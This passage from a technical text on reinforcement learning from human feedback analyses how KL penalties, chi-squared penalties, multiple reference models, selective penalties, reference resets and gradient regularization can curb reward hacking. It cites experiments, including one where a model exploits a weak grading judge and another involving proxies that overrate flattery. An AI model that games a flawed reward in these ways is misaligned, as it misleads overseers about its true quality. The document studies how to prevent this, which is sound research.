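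*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory and small planning experiments. A KL penalty preserves variety and helps a model generalise if the base model is capable, but it can hold back a weak one.

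## Can one anchor block exploits and still let flaws be corrected?

A single anchor can block exploits and still let flaws be corrected only if the corrections require sufficiently less KL divergence from the reference model than the exploits do. Training normally uses the same KL coefficient τ for every prompt, so a value that suits one prompt may be wrong for another. Munos and colleagues, for example, average the KL divergence over all prompts and multiply the average by τ.

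### Two prompts that share an anchor

In the previous section's example, the reference gave a flawed response 95% of the time, and 70% of people preferred the alternative. The alternative had a payoff advantage of Δ = 0.2 and became the more common response when τ fell below about 0.068.

On a second prompt, the reference nearly always gives an ordinary answer, but one time in a million it gives an exploit. The preference model wrongly predicts that 90% of people would prefer the exploit, so the exploit's advantage is 0.4. The exploit's log-odds under the reference are −13.8, so the trained policy gives it more often than the ordinary answer when 0.4/τ exceeds 13.8, which happens when τ is below about 0.029.

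The last column of the table changes the first prompt, so that the better response is as rare as the exploit.

| Anchor strength τ | Better response (5% under the reference) | Exploit (one in a million) | Better response (one in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 74% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.04 | 89% | 2.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.03 | 98% | 38% | 0.1% |
| 0.02 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 2.2% |
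| 0.01 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

When τ is between 0.029 and 0.068, the better response is in the majority and the exploit is not. This is a low standard, and a stricter one may be impossible to meet. For example, keeping the exploit below one in a thousand requires τ above 0.058, but raising the better response to 90% requires τ below 0.039.

If the better response has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model, correcting the flaw requires a τ below about 0.014. At values that low, the exploit already dominates on the other prompt, so no single τ both blocks the exploit and corrects the flaw.

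For prompts with two responses, the general condition is

Δ_good / log(odds against the good response) > Δ_exploit / log(odds against the exploit)

where the odds are the reference's. For a rare response, the logarithm is almost exactly the KL divergence of a policy that always gives it. The wanted change must therefore offer more payoff per nat of departure than the exploit does. Here the better response offers 0.068 per nat and the exploit 0.029.

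The penalty depends on how rare a response is under the reference, whatever the reason. It is as large for an excellent proof that a weak reference model almost never produces as for equally rare nonsense that the preference model wrongly rates highly.

Whether a workable τ exists also depends on the type of reward. RLHF scores grow with the log-odds of a preference, so they exaggerate near-unanimous preferences. If the spurious preference were 99%, the exploit would gain 0.33 per nat in RLHF and the better response 0.29, so no τ would work. In the preference game, where the exploit's advantage can't exceed 0.5, the figures would be 0.035 and 0.068, so a workable τ would still exist.

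### Charging more for large changes

A KL penalty stays small even when the policy makes a very rare response fairly common. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to 10% adds only about 1.1 nats. The same change adds about 10,000 to the chi-squared penalty, which depends on the square of π(y)/μ(y).

Suppose training subtracts τ/2 times this penalty. On a prompt with two responses, a response with reference probability p and advantage Δ then gets a probability of

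p + p(1 − p)Δ/τ

until this reaches 1. At τ = 0.01, the policy always gives the better response on the first prompt and gives the exploit 0.004% of the time on the second. The exploit takes over only below τ = 0.0000008, so the range of workable settings is enormous.

The improvement comes from the chi-squared penalty ranking rare responses by a different criterion, the product of advantage and reference probability. If the good response and the exploit are equally rare, an exploit with the larger advantage still wins. When the good response is rarer, chi-squared can be worse than KL. Suppose the good response has a probability of one in 10,000 and an advantage of 0.3, while the exploit has a probability of one in 1,000 and an advantage of 0.1. With a KL penalty, the good response takes over and the exploit doesn't for any τ between 0.014 and 0.033. With chi-squared, the exploit always takes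 over first as τ falls.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give a statistical reason for using chi-squared. A reward model's average squared error on the reference's responses, together with the chi-squared divergence between the trained policy and the reference, limits its average error on the trained policy's responses. They add the chi-squared penalty to the usual KL penalty, which makes their method a small change to direct preference optimization (DPO), a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

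In their example, the reference policy gives a decent response half the time and a poor one nearly half the time. It also has two rare responses, one excellent and one worthless, each with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the data. There is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the reward model may then mistake the worthless one for the excellent one. If it does, solving for the two policies at n = 10,000 and τ = 0.05 shows that the policy with only the KL penalty gives the worthless response 69% of the time. With the combined penalty, the policy gives it 0.05% of the time and gives the decent response almost always. A stronger KL penalty would also work here, since at τ = 0.11 the policy gives the decent response 98% of the time, but Huang and colleagues prove that every KL strength does badly in a more elaborate version of the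 example.

They guarantee that the policy does nearly as well as any other policy whose responses the reference gives often enough, assuming each response has a single true score. They prove that no method can offer the same guarantee for general preference games, and their self-play version needs the reference to cover more policies.

Experiments are less favourable to chi-squared. In Tang and colleagues' runs, it raised Mistral's win rate less than the ordinary KL penalty did. Bakshi and Bose prove that a chi-squared rule is the best possible for a planner that knows only how widely the reward model's errors vary. But when they compared policies at equal KL divergence from the reference, chi-squared and KL gave similar true returns, so chi-squared helped mainly because the planner stayed closer to the reference.

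### Using several references

Another approach is to penalise distance from several models at once, in the hope that they have different faults. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) shows what this does. If the penalty is a weighted average of KL divergences, with weights α_i that add up to one, then

Σ α_i KL(π‖μ_i) = KL(π‖μ̂) + constant

where μ̂(y) is proportional to the product of the μ_i(y), each raised to the power α_i. Several anchors are therefore equivalent to one anchor whose log-odds are the weighted average of theirs.

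Adding a second reference model can help. Suppose the second model gives the better response on the first prompt 60% of the time, and each model has a weight of one half. The average log-odds of the better response rise from −2.94 to −1.27, and it becomes the more common response at any τ below 0.16. If both models give the exploit one time in a million, the exploit's threshold stays at 0.029. The workable range of τ is then 0.029 to 0.16, more than double what it was with one model.

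However, one model that almost never gives a good response can cancel out another that gives it often. If the first model gives it one time in a million and the second 10% of the time, its threshold is only 0.025, still too low. If any reference gives a response zero probability, the policy can't produce it. Models trained on similar text may also share faults, which averaging does not remove.

The evidence so far is mostly theoretical. According to *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025), the experiments accompanying the exact solution use only two references, so it is untested with more.

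### Applying the penalty selectively

If developers could tell which responses the proxy overrates, they could anchor only those. He et al. try this with image generators in GARDO. For each image, they compute the share of the batch it beats on the proxy reward, then subtract the average share it beats on two other reward models. A large difference suggests that only the proxy rates the image highly. The KL penalty applies only to the images with the largest differences. GARDO also resets the reference and gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest.

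In one experiment, the proxy checked whether images contained the right objects in the right numbers and positions. HPSv3, a model of human preferences that played no part in training, measured quality:

| Training | Proxy score | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| Penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| Selective penalty and resets | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
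| Full GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO matched the proxy score of training without a penalty and avoided most of the loss in quality. Quality was still below the original model's, so some exploitation probably remained. The ordinary penalty fully preserved quality but led to a lower proxy score. GARDO also made a rare ability more common. After training on images with up to nine objects, the model drew ten correctly 38% of the time, compared with 1% for the original model and 28% after training without a penalty.

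The method works only if the other reward models don't share the proxy's mistake. Bakshi and Bose found that the disagreement among five reward models trained on the same labels understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8, because the models had learned the same mistakes. GARDO's extra models come from other projects, which should help. But He and colleagues also use both models to measure success, so HPSv3 is a fairer test.

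*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a different selection rule for tasks with a verifier. It compares the policy with the reference only on responses that the verifier accepts. The penalty is KL(μ⁺‖π⁺), where μ⁺ and π⁺ are the two models' distributions over accepted responses. This penalty is zero if a model replaces wrong answers with right ones and the right answers keep their relative proportions, so it doesn't preserve the reference's errors. But if the verifier accepts an exploit that the reference already uses, the penalty protects that exploit along with the correct answers.

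### Resetting the reference

Resets let a policy move far from the original model while each round stays strongly anchored. But with one player and a fixed reward, k rounds at strength τ reach the same optimum as one round at τ/k, as an earlier section showed, so at the optimum resets can't separate good changes from exploits any better than a weaker anchor can. The same holds in the two-prompt example, because its payoff advantages don't depend on the opponent. With τ = 0.1 in each round, the better response rises to 28%, 74%, 95% and 99% over four rounds. The exploit stays below 1% for two rounds, then reaches 14% in the third and 90% in the fourth.

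Real training doesn't always follow this pattern. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters in place of human judges. They compared a fixed reference with one reset every 200 steps. Resets raised the share of summaries that the gold model scored above existing ones from 62% to 78% for a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, from 69% to 76% for a larger Pythia model, and from 54% to 70% for a small Qwen model. The share stayed at 82% for a larger Qwen model.

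They then compared a fixed reference at τ = 0.06 with resets at τ = 0.3. After five rounds, the resets should reach the same optimum as the fixed reference. The proxy rewards were similar at that point, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. Neither the weaker fixed penalties they tried nor lowering τ in stages with the original reference matched this result.

Their explanation is that each round of training settles in a flatter region, where small changes to the network's parameters hardly affect the reward. At the start of a round, the proxy reward rises quickly and the gradient becomes large. After the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks and the policy moves there. The proxy also became more accurate on the policy's responses during this phase. The next round starts from the flatter region and penalises the policy for leaving it.

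Ackermann and colleagues argue that flatness should go with accuracy because true quality usually changes gradually between similar responses. If a small change in a response causes a big jump in its proxy score, the proxy is probably wrong about one of the two versions. Their proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, so it doesn't directly cover language models, which choose among discrete tokens.

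Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give another reason why resets can help. In ordinary gradient training, a common and fairly good response can grow faster than a rarer but better one and displace it. They construct a case in which the original model gives the best response at least a sixth of the time, yet training makes it extremely rare before it recovers. The average reward rises throughout, but the number of steps needed to reach a target reward grows exponentially as the target approaches the maximum. A KL penalty weak enough to permit the best policy is too weak to prevent this collapse. With resets, the penalty can be strong in every round, and if training solves each round accurately enough, then on most prompts the best response stays at least half as common as it was originally.

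This theory can't explain the summarisation result, where the proxy rewards were similar with and without resets. It also takes the reward as given. If the reward is faulty, the "best" response may be the exploit, and resets would help training reach it.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues list several published recipes that reset the reference model, including ProRL and methods behind the DeepSeek and Kimi models. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also resets the optimiser's stored state, and keeps the KL penalty because it helps maintain variety and limits overfitting to spurious rewards. The usual reason for resets is that a growing KL penalty stalls training. But a smaller τ did not match resets in the summarisation experiments, which suggests that they have some other benefit too.

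### Training towards flat regions directly

Ackermann and colleagues also tried to produce the flatness without an anchor. Their method, gradient regularization, subtracts a multiple of the gradient's squared size from the objective. To estimate which way to move the parameters to make the gradient smaller, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it, computes the gradient again on the same responses, and uses the difference between the two.

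They tested it on general instructions with Qwen models, using GPT-4.1 Nano both to label the training comparisons and to judge the results. The table gives win rates against a fixed set of answers:

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
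| Resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization did best at every size. Resets had no clear advantage over a fixed reference here, so their large gain on summaries may not carry over to other tasks. When the researchers repeated the whole process twice more for the middle size, gradient regularization did best in one run and resets did best in the other, which had the most accurate reward model.

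The difference was larger when a weak language model graded mathematics answers. Without a penalty, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to exploit the judge, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization, though the researchers did not tune the strength of either for this task.

Gradient regularization looks weaker on summaries. In single runs comparing ways to implement it, the small Pythia model reached at most 58%, against 78% with resets. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method can also favour an exploit if the proxy's error covers a broad, flat region. A general tendency to overrate flattery might be such an error, since rewording a flattering answer would hardly change its score.

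### What a developer can measure

Developers can estimate in advance whether one τ will work for the problems they know of. For each known fault, they need the reference's odds against the better response and the share of people who prefer that response. For each known exploit, they need the reference's odds against it and the proxy's preference for it. Dividing each response's payoff advantage by the logarithm of the odds against it gives the τ at which it becomes more likely than the alternative.

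If the thresholds are in the wrong order, changing the reference may help more than changing the penalty. Suppose developers fine-tune the reference on good examples until a response it used to give one time in a million appears 1% of the time. That response's threshold rises from 0.014 to 0.044, above the exploit's 0.029. The examples must be free of exploits, because fine-tuning can make those more common too.

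Developers need about three million samples from the reference to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million exploit at least once. If the trained policy produces the exploit more often, they can collect examples from the policy, average the ratio of reference to policy probability, μ(y)/π(y), over them, and multiply by the exploit's share of the policy's responses. This estimates the exploit's probability under the reference, although for long responses a few examples may dominate the average.

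After training, the log-ratio log[π(y)/μ(y)] measures how much the policy has promoted each response. In the two-prompt example at τ = 0.04, the exploit makes up only 2% of responses on its prompt, but its log-ratio is 10, compared with 2.9 for the better response on the other prompt, so sorting responses by log-ratio would put the exploit first. At an exact optimum, τ times the difference between two responses' log-ratios equals the difference in their payoffs, so developers can also check whether the trained policy satisfies this equation.

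A high log-ratio can also belong to a rare response that deserved promotion, so people have to judge the responses at the top of the list, and it matters who judges them. Bakshi and Bose used human comparisons to set how hard their robot searched. When the comparisons came from the person whose labels had trained the reward model, the robot relied too heavily on that model and opened the drawer in 5 of 10 attempts, whereas with someone else's comparisons it searched cautiously and succeeded in all 10.
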